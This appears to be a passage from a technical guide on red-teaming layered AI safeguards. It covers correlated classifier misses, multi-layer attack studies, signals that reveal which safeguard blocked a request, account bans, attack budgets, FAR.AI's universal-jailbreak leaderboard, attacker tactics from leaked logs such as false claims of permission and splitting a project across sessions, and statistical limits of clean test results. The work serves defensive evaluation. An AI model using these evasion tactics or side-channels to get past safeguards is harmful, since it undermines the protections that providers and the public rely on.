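### What Anthropic's test leaves unchecked

The final system's rate is very uncertain because it is based on only one high-risk vulnerability. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The campaigns also differed, since Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the two cascades, and the systems guarded different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model matters much less than the classifiers.

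A more serious gap is that the results for the final system come only from the reward programme. Participants in that programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade without a probe either, but experts outside it then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so it would be unwise to assume that experts would fail against the final system.

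The questions covered only weapons of mass destruction. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. A good result on biology is therefore weak evidence about cybersecurity or fraud, even for the same model.

The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% that the first system refused in an earlier study. The paper's own implementation of the older design refused 0.073%, and against that baseline the drop is about a third. Two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. Even at 0.05%, refusals could affect one group heavily. If biologists sent 0.1% of requests and received half of all refusals, the classifier would refuse a quarter of their requests.

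Another gap is how the team scored partial replies in a separate comparison of classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges. It counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point during the reply, even though some harmful text might already have reached the user. The team acknowledges that this scoring may underestimate attack success.

### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

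If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss 1%. This is right only if their misses are independent. When one misses a fraction $p$ of attacks, the other misses $q$, and the correlation between their misses is $r$, the chance that both miss is

$$pq + r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when the correlation between their misses is $r = 0$, but 5.5% do when $r = 0.5$. The second classifier still helps with correlated misses, but much less than it would if the misses were uncorrelated.

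Two classifiers can have correlated misses even if they share no training data or design. Suppose 10% of attacks are hard to recognise, and each classifier misses 91% of those and 1% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the classifiers err independently within each group, 8.3% of all attacks get past both classifiers, because most of the hard ones do.

To estimate the correlation, the tester needs every layer's verdict on the same prompts, even if an earlier layer would normally have blocked them. Cunningham and colleagues compared safeguards this way on recorded attacks. The probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with the external classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two external classifiers. This supports combining different kinds of safeguard, though the recorded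 attacks couldn't adapt to the combination.

### An experiment with seven layers

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak trained refusals. The safeguards were a guard model trained to classify requests and replies, two activation probes, two filters for unnatural text, an instruction encouraging refusal, and a program that runs altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority result. In three independent runs, the researchers used automated attacks to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

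The study measures three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- whether the same harmful requests get past different safeguards when the attacker adapts to each one separately
- whether different safeguards miss the same prompt, which is what the formula describes
- how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack

When the attacker adapted to each safeguard separately, pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model had correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Most of the overlap came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, rather than from a weakness the safeguards shared. Two runs of the same attack against the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair was detectably above that. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded without safeguards removed 71% of the average correlation.

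Four of the seven safeguards each returned the model's own reply unchanged on at least 770 of the 800 shared prompts. Two of those four blocked nothing, so their misses were identical to each other's and to those of the model with no safeguard. Without the undefended baseline, a tester might conclude that the two safeguards shared a specific weakness, when neither was doing anything.

The baseline can also show that a high block rate overstates how much a safeguard helps. On Llama-2, a model with stronger trained refusals, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts written to attack that model, but it barely changed which attacks succeeded because nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

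The tests of the assembled stack are the most useful part for a provider. With the guard model removed, attacks on Vicuna-7B succeeded 65% to 75% of the time against each of the six remaining safeguards individually.

| Way of estimating success against all six | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the six individual rates | 14% |
| Counting requests that got past every safeguard separately | 47% |
| Attacking the assembled stack | 57% |

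Six layers did better than the strongest of them alone, at 65%, but the improvement was much smaller than either calculation predicted. False positives were also more common than expected. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused in at least one test. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that were not refused in any of the separate tests. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the instructions, which affects how the model and the other layers respond.

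The results also depended on the attack. One automated attack succeeded 3% of the time against the guard model, while a different attack, run by a language model, succeeded 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many tries.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used two small, old models, single-message attacks and mostly weak safeguards, so we can learn little from their percentages about a current commercial stack. Their method also doesn't work when a safeguard almost never fails, because there are too few misses to calculate a useful correlation. Attacking the assembled system is therefore even more important when the stack is strong.

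A tester can attack the full stack and then repeat the attacks with one layer removed at a time, with equal attacker effort each time, because unequal effort can distort the comparison. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ways of protecting secrets in a prompt and reported that one defence leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277.

The same study found that an output filter alone prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. Without the filter, a combination of defences that relied on the model's cooperation did leak, but its worst leak scored 0.10 for severity, compared with at least 0.9 when each defence was used alone. A layer can therefore be worth keeping because it limits damage, even if it doesn't prevent every failure. A tester who counts only successful attacks would miss this benefit.

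### Whether responses reveal which layer acted

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that layered safeguards are weaker when attackers can see which component blocked a request. Providers disclose some of this information deliberately, as Anthropic does with the Claude API's category field. Other clues may be accidental, such as the wording of an error, the delay before it appears, or the point where a reply breaks off.

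To look for such clues, the tester collects blocked requests, uses the logs to identify which layer blocked each one, and records everything an ordinary user could observe about the response. The tester then trains a simple program on half of the cases to predict the layer from these observations, and tests it on the other half. Suppose the second half contains 300 responses, 100 from each of three layers. Random guessing would get about 100 right, and would reach 120 only about 1% of the time. If the program gets 240 right, the responses reveal a lot about which layer blocked the request.

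Repeating the test with only the timing, then only the message, helps locate the leak. The tester should collect responses at different times of day, since a busy server can cause delays unrelated to safeguards.

A provider can give every refusal the same wording and hold back quick ones until a standard delay has passed. Replies cut off partway are harder to disguise, because the provider would have to check each reply in full before showing any of it, which would make every user wait. Removing the category field would also inconvenience honest developers, who use it to work out why their software stopped. The provider can rerun the layered attacks with and without these details to see whether hiding them is worth the inconvenience.

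### Testing logs, review and bans

Most attack tests give the attackers as many accounts as they need and never ban any. OpenAI, for example, disabled its bans for UK AISI's biological tests. By the end of testing, developing a universal attack triggered so many moderation flags that OpenAI expected a real attacker to be noticed and eventually banned. This is plausible, but the tests couldn't confirm it because the bans were off.

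An easy way to check whether account bans would stop an attack is to apply the provider's ban rule to the recorded attempts afterwards. Suppose a successful attack took 400 attempts, moderation flagged 20% of them, and the provider bans an account after 10 flags. Each account would last about 50 attempts, so the attacker would need eight accounts. The bans would hardly matter if a new account costs a few dollars and takes five minutes to open, but they might stop the attack if each account requires a verified identity.

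Attackers who know they can be banned will behave differently from those in the recording, so the provider also needs a live test. The attackers get a fixed number of accounts and have to complete the prohibited task before every account is banned. Using several accounts for one task also tests whether the provider can link them. Staff who review flagged accounts shouldn't know when the test is taking place, or they may look harder than usual.

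Reviewers can't find what the system never recorded, so the tester compares the attackers' own record of requests with the provider's logs and looks for missing entries or verdicts. To test the review process, the tester can plant 30 attack sessions among ordinary ones and measure how many the reviewers find and how long they take. If the reviewers find 24 but take three days, while the attackers need only two hours to succeed, review won't prevent the first harmful reply, but it may still limit how long the attackers can keep using the technique.

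The planted sessions should include some from legitimate security researchers whose work triggers many flags. A rule that bans every attacker within an hour is much less attractive if it also bans half of those researchers.

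## Choosing attacks and how much effort to spend

Testers can try only a tiny sample of the attacks users might invent, so their results depend on where the attacks come from and how long the attackers keep trying. Attacks can come from fixed lists, programs that search for them, expert red teams, and members of the public who compete for rewards.

### Four sources of attacks

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability | Worth of a clean result |
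|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static attack set | Low, mostly model fees | Techniques known when someone compiled the list | Nearly exact | Rules out easy, known attacks |
| Automated search | Grows with the number of queries | Variations that the program can generate | Good, if the tester keeps the program and settings | Shows that this program failed within its budget |
| Expert red team | High, mostly skilled labour | New ideas, including gaps between components | Poor, because it depends on who took part | Substantial, if they knew the design and had enough time |
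| Public bounty | Staff time, plus prizes if anyone wins | Wide but uneven | Very poor | Depends on how many skilled people really tried |

A static set of attacks is best for comparisons, because a tester can run the same attacks before and after a change or against several providers. But providers patch popular public attacks, so Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, mostly wrote fresh versions based on the ideas behind public techniques. Old prompts still belong in the set because people keep sharing them. The security company Bitsight found some from 2023 still in circulation.

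An automated search revises its attacks based on the results and can run overnight. When it finds no successful attack, the safeguard may be strong or the search may be weak. The tester can check by running the same search against a safeguard that experts have already beaten. If the search fails there too, its failure against the new safeguard is very little evidence that the new safeguard is strong.

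Experts notice weaknesses that automated searches weren't programmed to look for, such as the product settings that let malicious content past OpenAI's moderation in UK AISI's tests. But experts are expensive, and two teams given the same task may find completely different weaknesses.

A bounty reaches people the provider would not have thought to hire. Of all the kinds of testing, it is the hardest to interpret when no jailbreaks are reported, because people who find one may not report it. According to AI Frontiers, independent researchers face inconsistent reporting channels and confidentiality agreements. They may also violate the provider's usage policy just by looking for jailbreaks, without clear legal protection. Someone who wants to use or sell a jailbreak has even less reason to report it.

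The prize also affects who takes part. An expert who expects to work 200 hours for a 10% chance of winning $35,000 would earn an average of $17.50 an hour, so most experts will do something else. A provider can make a bounty much more informative by asking participants to log their hours and paying them something for serious attempts that fail. Even then, the provider shouldn't rely on the bounty alone, since Anthropic's bounty missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts later found.

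### Budgets in queries, hours, money and accounts

An attack budget needs separate units for queries, labour and accounts because different attackers run short of different things. An automated search uses many queries and very little labour, while an expert may need only a few hundred queries but a week of work. The number of accounts matters whenever the provider bans users.

Suppose one attack takes 20,000 queries, three hours of work, $400 in fees and 40 accounts. If each account needs a verified identity, getting the accounts is the main obstacle, and a tester who reports only the $400 leaves it out.

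The budget should depend on the requirement the test is meant to check. For example, a risk model like the one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which UK AISI calls an "uplift model", might show that the risk is acceptable only if a bypass takes at least 100 hours to find. A 20-hour test could then show that the safeguard is inadequate, but not that it is good enough.

Past results are a rough guide to how many hours to allow. The successful attacks cited above took from ten minutes to 30 hours, and UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours. The attackers worked to different definitions of success, so these times don't form a trend, but they suggest that a two-hour expert session is far too short for a well-defended model.

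Ten people with 20 hours each will probably try a wider range of ideas than one person with 200 hours. But if the best attack takes 30 hours to develop, all ten will stop before they finish it. A mixed plan might give several people 20 hours each and then let the two most promising continue for another 100.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI published the results of running the same static attacks against four companies' models, which show how much a tester can learn from attacks that take little effort. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, someone could find some of the building blocks with about 15 minutes of searching.

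The techniques can form more than 100 million combined attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work. No attack changed in response to a model's answers.

The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Trying all 1,500 attacks on every request against four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the team screened the attacks in three stages.

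1. Each attack tried eight requests per domain and went forward in a domain if at least four succeeded. This took 240,000 attempts.
2. The survivors tried 24 new requests in that domain and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks tried all 72 requests. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak in that domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54.

The first stage rarely discards a good attack. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight, which is enough to pass. One that works on only 30% has about a 19% chance of passing, and the second stage removes nearly all of those. Other testers with small budgets could use the same method.

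| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Total | Average cost per find in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expert judgement made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Many of the attacks share techniques, so the totals don't mean that Grok has 448 separate weaknesses.

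The expert's attacks tended to succeed more often where random attacks did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the two weaker models and five domains. A tester could therefore run a low-effort random search first and assign experts to the domains where it worked best. This won't help with a model like Claude Fable 5, for which the random search found no universal jailbreaks.

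Each domain also needs its own results. The expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. A tester who looked only at biology would have reported a clear improvement.

### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the cost of the random search on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. FAR.AI also gives a figure of more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a statistical estimate, not the amount FAR.AI spent without success. If a universal jailbreak exists, FAR.AI is 95% confident that an attacker searching the same way would have to spend at least that much to find one.

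The same $14,200 appears wherever the random search found nothing, including for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. So it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any one safeguard.

Timm and colleagues calculate it with a model of a thrifty attacker, who gives each candidate attack eight tries, tests the promising ones more thoroughly, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is

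$$\bar c\,\left[8 + \bar s\,(103-8)\right]\times\frac{N}{W}\times R$$

where $\bar c$ is the average price of an attempt, $\bar s$ is the share of candidates that pass the first screen, and 103 is the number of attempts needed to confirm that an attack is reliable. $N$ is the number of candidates and $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests. $R$ raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other, because an attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find. When the search finds nothing, $W$ would be zero and the cost infinite, so the team uses a value of about 3, the most successes that would be reasonably consistent with finding none.

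Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, one in 50 passes both tests, and none are near-copies. Each candidate takes 17.5 attempts on average, so the search costs about $44. If the attacker skipped the screen and gave every candidate 103 attempts, the search would cost about $258. In FAR.AI's results, skipping the screen made the search roughly 5 to 11 times as expensive for Grok and Gemini.

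This formula gives costs of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 in the four domains where the random search succeeded, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. The simple average can be much lower. For Grok in cybersecurity, it is $24, while the formula gives $206. FAR.AI's headline comparison uses simple averages for the weak models but a modelled minimum for the strong ones. If we use the formula for all of them, the $14,200 minimum for the strong models is about 140 times the cost of Grok's cheapest domain and 46 times the cost of Gemini's.

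All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they include the fees for using the model but not the work of building the tools.

### Why FAR.AI calls its test a floor

FAR.AI used its set of techniques to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a provider's safeguards must prevent known or easily discovered combinations of the techniques from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Several providers already run such defences and have described them publicly. Failing the standard is strong evidence of poor protection, because the attacks take little effort and the defences are known. The standard also gives buyers and governments a shared way to compare providers.

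Passing proves much less than failing. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks because a separate search for every model and request would have cost too much. Each attack was a single message, sometimes with one scripted follow-up, and the models had no tools. The red-teamer didn't tailor the 500 designed attacks to any model. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, although UK AISI's experts had found one before OpenAI updated the safeguards. Both results may be right, but FAR.AI's test can't show whether the same experts would succeed again.

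The grading probably led FAR.AI to undercount successes. Team members labelled 600 replies and compared their labels with the automated grader's. The grader wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the successes, including 20 of 60 in biology. If that biology rate held throughout, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the required 75%.

The actual misses can't be spread that evenly, because the grader recognised ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Still, the clean biology results for the two weaker models are somewhat suspect. Nobody knows how often the grader misses successful attacks on well-defended models, because the labellers found none in the 200 replies they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

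FAR.AI may also have overstated how useful some replies were. The grader checked whether an answer was specific, relevant and complete, but didn't establish whether it was correct.

### What persistence adds

Testers who use adaptive attacks have to decide how long to run them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* shows how much this can matter. In each round, an attacking model sent ten prompts to a model whose instructions contained three secrets, then used the replies to write the next ten. The researchers called a leak critical if its severity score was at least 0.9 out of 1, which in practice meant that the model had revealed all three secrets.

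| Defence | Round of first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| A stated order of priority among instructions | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |

With a budget of 25 rounds, all six defences avoid a critical leak. With 100 rounds, three fail, and with 300, five do. The study warns against stopping before 50 to 100 rounds, but its results suggest that even 100 is too few, since two of the defences failed only after that point.

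The attacker's scores stayed near zero for most of each campaign, then jumped to a critical leak in a single round with almost no warning. A tester therefore shouldn't end a test early just because the attacks seem to be making no progress. Readers shouldn't rely too heavily on the exact rounds in the table, since each of the five defences that failed had only one long campaign, and another might have taken more or fewer rounds.

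The attacker matters as much as the number of rounds. Without any of these defences, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 to reach its worst leak. Claude may resist better, but each model also wrote the attacks against itself, so Claude may instead have been a less effective attacker.

The output filter's perfect record also needs qualification. The filter blocked any reply that contained text copied from the hidden instructions, and the grader also looked for exact copies, so a reply that revealed a secret in disguised form would have got past both. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest adding a grader that checks meaning. They ran the filter alone three times and all the defences combined three times, with 5,000 attacks in each run. That makes 30,000 attacks, but they report a total of 15,000. Most of the researchers work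 for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

This kind of filter also requires an exact list of what to block, which a provider can write for its own passwords but not for every sentence that would help someone make a weapon.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks side by side

The short and long campaigns in that study used the same adaptive attacker, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of adapting from the effect of trying for longer. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. It proposes a safeguard called LADE, which uses the probabilities that a model gives to every possible first token of its reply. Harmful requests tend to produce similar patterns of probabilities, even when the most likely token is not a refusal. LADE blocks a request if its pattern is close enough to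 those of known harmful requests.

The researchers tested LADE and four guard models, using the same 50 harmful requests and the same search effort against each. They ran a standard attack that did not account for the safeguard and an adaptive attack that used full knowledge of how the safeguard worked.

| Safeguard | Detected under the standard attack | Detected under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
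| LADE | 100% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61.3% | 0% |

LADE, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard performed about equally well on the standard test, but under the adaptive attack LADE detected 24 of the 50 requests, WildGuard detected 11 and Llama Guard 3 detected only one. Someone choosing a safeguard from the standard results would have overestimated all three and missed the differences between them.

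Lee and colleagues think LADE resisted attacks better because it reads the target model's own output. The attacker has to change that output enough to avoid detection and still get a harmful answer from the same model. With a separate guard model, avoiding detection and getting a harmful answer are more independent tasks.

They also tried to repair LADE by adding examples of attacks that had evaded it. Detection of similar attacks rose from 42% to 93.5%, while false positives rose from 2.2% to 5.4%. When they adapted the attack to the repaired version, its detection rate fell from 96% to 48%. The original version's rate fell to 24% in the same comparison, so the repair helped, but much less than it had appeared to against attacks that were not adapted to it.

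These results are a worst case for a hosted service because the attacker could see LADE's internal calculations and threshold, which a provider can keep private. The target was a small open model, and the percentages measure detection, not how many of the undetected requests led to a harmful answer.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, concluded that defences which look strong against fixed attacks often fail once attackers adapt to them.

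Adaptation made no clear difference in Shkolnikov's tests, but attackers had at most ten attempts per scenario. In the study of hidden secrets, ten attempts was a single round, and the weakest of the defences listed above lasted 39.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, includes a retry budget in the Frontier Hazard Tracker it launched in December 2026. For prompt injection, the tracker measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks. iAfrica reports success rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but iAfrica doesn't say by how much.

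A provider can't infer the success rate within 500 attacks from the success rate within 15. If every attack had the same small chance of success, independently of the others, a rate of 2.3% within 15 would grow to about 54% within 500. If instead only 2.3% of the test scenarios contained a real weakness, the rate would stay at 2.3% however long the attacker kept trying. The provider would need a longer test to find out which is closer to the truth.

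### How real attackers behave

Test attacks can also differ from what criminals do. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, analyzes prompt logs that attackers accidentally left exposed. The logs came from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had all levels of skill and mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

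Attackers most often claimed to own the target system or to have permission to attack it. Others described their work as a security competition, used neutral wording, or spread a harmful project over several sessions. When a model refused, one attacker switched to an uncensored one, which complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

Another attacker, who seemed to know little about programming, wanted tools to overwhelm websites with traffic and apparently controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs. The model wrote the basic tool before it began to object, repeatedly and firmly. A tester who graded only the end of that conversation would count the refusal as a success for the safeguard.

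FAR.AI's test would have missed this case because it used one request and at most one follow-up. A test for a coding product should also include long sessions in which the model can run programs and edit files. The tester should record what the attacker had obtained before the first refusal. Some sessions should continue the next day or from another account, since a safeguard that checks one conversation at a time will miss the rest of the project.

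The logs are poor evidence about the most capable attackers. Everyone in the sample was careless enough to leave the logs exposed, and more careful people may use more sophisticated methods. The logs also come mainly from people writing software, so they provide little evidence about biological misuse. Cisco Talos doesn't report what share of harmful requests succeeded, so a tester can use the logs to decide which kinds of attack to include but not to estimate an attack success rate.

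False claims of permission are awkward to test because an honest security consultant may write the same words. Suppose a tester sends the same 200 requests twice, once with a true claim of permission and once with a false one. A classifier that sees only the text will treat both sets alike, so if it blocks 80% of the attackers' requests, it will also block 80% of the consultants'. To tell them apart, the provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity or proof that the user controls the system. The tester should then spend part of the budget on attempts to fake that evidence.

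## What a result on a limited attack set can and cannot show

If no attack has succeeded by the end of testing, a red team can calculate how high the success rate could still be. That calculation treats the attacks as a random sample, so it may not hold for real attackers, who choose which attacks to use.

### No success in n attempts

If each attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that would happen only 5% of the time:

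$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of n independent attack attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 failed attempts and about 0.2% after 1,500. The true rate could be anywhere below the bound, including zero.

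At a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker who makes 1,500 such attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1-0.998^{1500}$, or about 95%. This follows from how the 0.2% was derived, as the rate at which 1,500 attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. A test with no successful attacks therefore can't rule out that an attacker who makes the same number of attempts would very probably succeed. To be 95% confident that this attacker has less than a 5% chance, the tester would need nearly 88,000 attempts with no successes, about 58 times as many as the attacker makes.

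A provider also has to consider the total number of failures across all its users. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the estimate for a million requests is 2,000 failures. The paper presents this only as a first approximation, because the estimate assumes independent requests and doesn't model adversarial behaviour.

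The attempts in a test are often not independent. Suppose a test makes 1,500 attempts by applying 15 techniques to 100 requests each. If a safeguard that stops a technique on one request usually stops it on the others, the test is closer to 15 independent trials than to 1,500. If none of the techniques succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of techniques that work is about 18%.

The attacker's attempts may not be independent either, so the 95% figure is only a guide. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general formula for success over repeated attempts when the chance of success varies between prompts.

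If the grader detects only three-quarters of successful attacks, the bound rises from 0.2% to about 0.27%. Running each prompt only once adds another error, because a model's answers can vary between runs. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict from a single run of Llama 3.1 8B differed from the majority verdict over 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts. Three runs per prompt reduced this to about 5%.

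### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about a model, that its rate of harmful replies is $p$ or that it is half of $p$. A clean result on $n$ prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-p/2}{1-p}\right)^{n}$$

AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. A result with no failures favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. The test can therefore give good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur checked eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

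Better attacks can make up for a small number of attempts. Kaur gives an illustrative campaign that would succeed 90% of the time if the risk is high and 10% if it is acceptable. One failure of this campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when comparing 0.1% with 0.05%. A campaign that succeeds equally often in both cases provides no evidence when it fails, however high its usual success rate. To estimate the two percentages, the tester has to run the campaign against safeguards of known strength, as with an automated search.

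### An adversary is not a random draw

If 20 of 100,000 possible attacks work, a tester who draws 1,500 at random has about a 74% chance of finding none that work. A tester who finds none would be right to report an upper bound of 0.2% on the success rate, since the true rate is 0.02%.

Unlike the tester, an attacker chooses each attempt based on earlier results, switching to another kind of attack after a few failures and trying variations after a near miss. Once an attack works, the attacker has no reason to use any other, so the success rate from then on is that of the best attack found, which may be 90%. The rule of three bounds the average success rate over the tester's list. It does not bound the success rate of an attacker who has found the best attack on that list or who has a different list.

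FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5. This supports only a narrow claim, that universal jailbreaks make up at most about 0.3% of similar random combinations. It also found none in 500 other attacks, but these don't tighten that bound because an expert chose them rather than sampling them at random.

Attackers can also choose when to attack. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) studies an attacker who has access to a robot or software agent but interferes only after it has passed its safety test. During the test, the system behaves just like one that nobody will attack, so making the test larger or stricter wouldn't reveal the difference. Singh proves that the expected number of extra failures then grows in proportion to the number of uses that nobody inspects. A user who has found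 a bypass can similarly withhold it until a bounty closes, and only continued monitoring would catch its later use.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A pass-or-fail test gives the same result for a prompt that never works and one that works once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish the two by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They either sample many replies or, with less computation, calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

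Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The researchers found that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

They fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test, then use the formula for a larger number of prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Under the formula, it falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts, so one prompt in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of at least about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least about 1.7%. A tester who sampled one reply to each of 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no harmful reply.

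Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the single worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that the ten riskiest prompts already follow the pattern of the extreme ones. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. The misuse experiments simulated attackers who don't adapt, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model. The method therefore estimates what the same test would have found if it had run for much longer, which is useful for a static attack set but less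 useful for a determined person.

Extrapolating from elicitation probabilities doesn't work if a server-side classifier blocks every harmful reply to the test prompts, because the probabilities are then all zero and there is no trend to extend. The provider could instead forecast from how close the classifier's scores came to letting attacks through, but it would have to validate that forecast separately.

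Later work mainly reduces the number of samples needed to measure rare failures. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) predict behaviour over very many attempts from a small number of samples, and take more of those samples on the harder problems. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers build a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which often gives harmful replies, and then correct for how much less likely the real model is to give each one. A reply that the unsafe version gives one time in ten and the real model one time in a million would count as one hundred-thousandth of a failure. This method requires the model's weights and a reliable automated judge, and it does not determine which prompts an attacker would send.

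### Guard models and unfamiliar prompts

The clearest evidence that a fixed list can mislead comes from a study of open guard models, which people can download and use as input classifiers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten of these models once on each of 1,445 prompts and measured the share that each model classified correctly. About 1,300 of the prompts came from public collections. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, and most of those place a request in a plausible professional setting.

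| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Someone choosing a model by its score on the public prompts would pick Qwen3Guard, but four of the other models did better on the new prompts. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points, so the results don't show which model is best on them. Qwen3Guard's score fell by much more than that, so the margin of error doesn't explain the drop.

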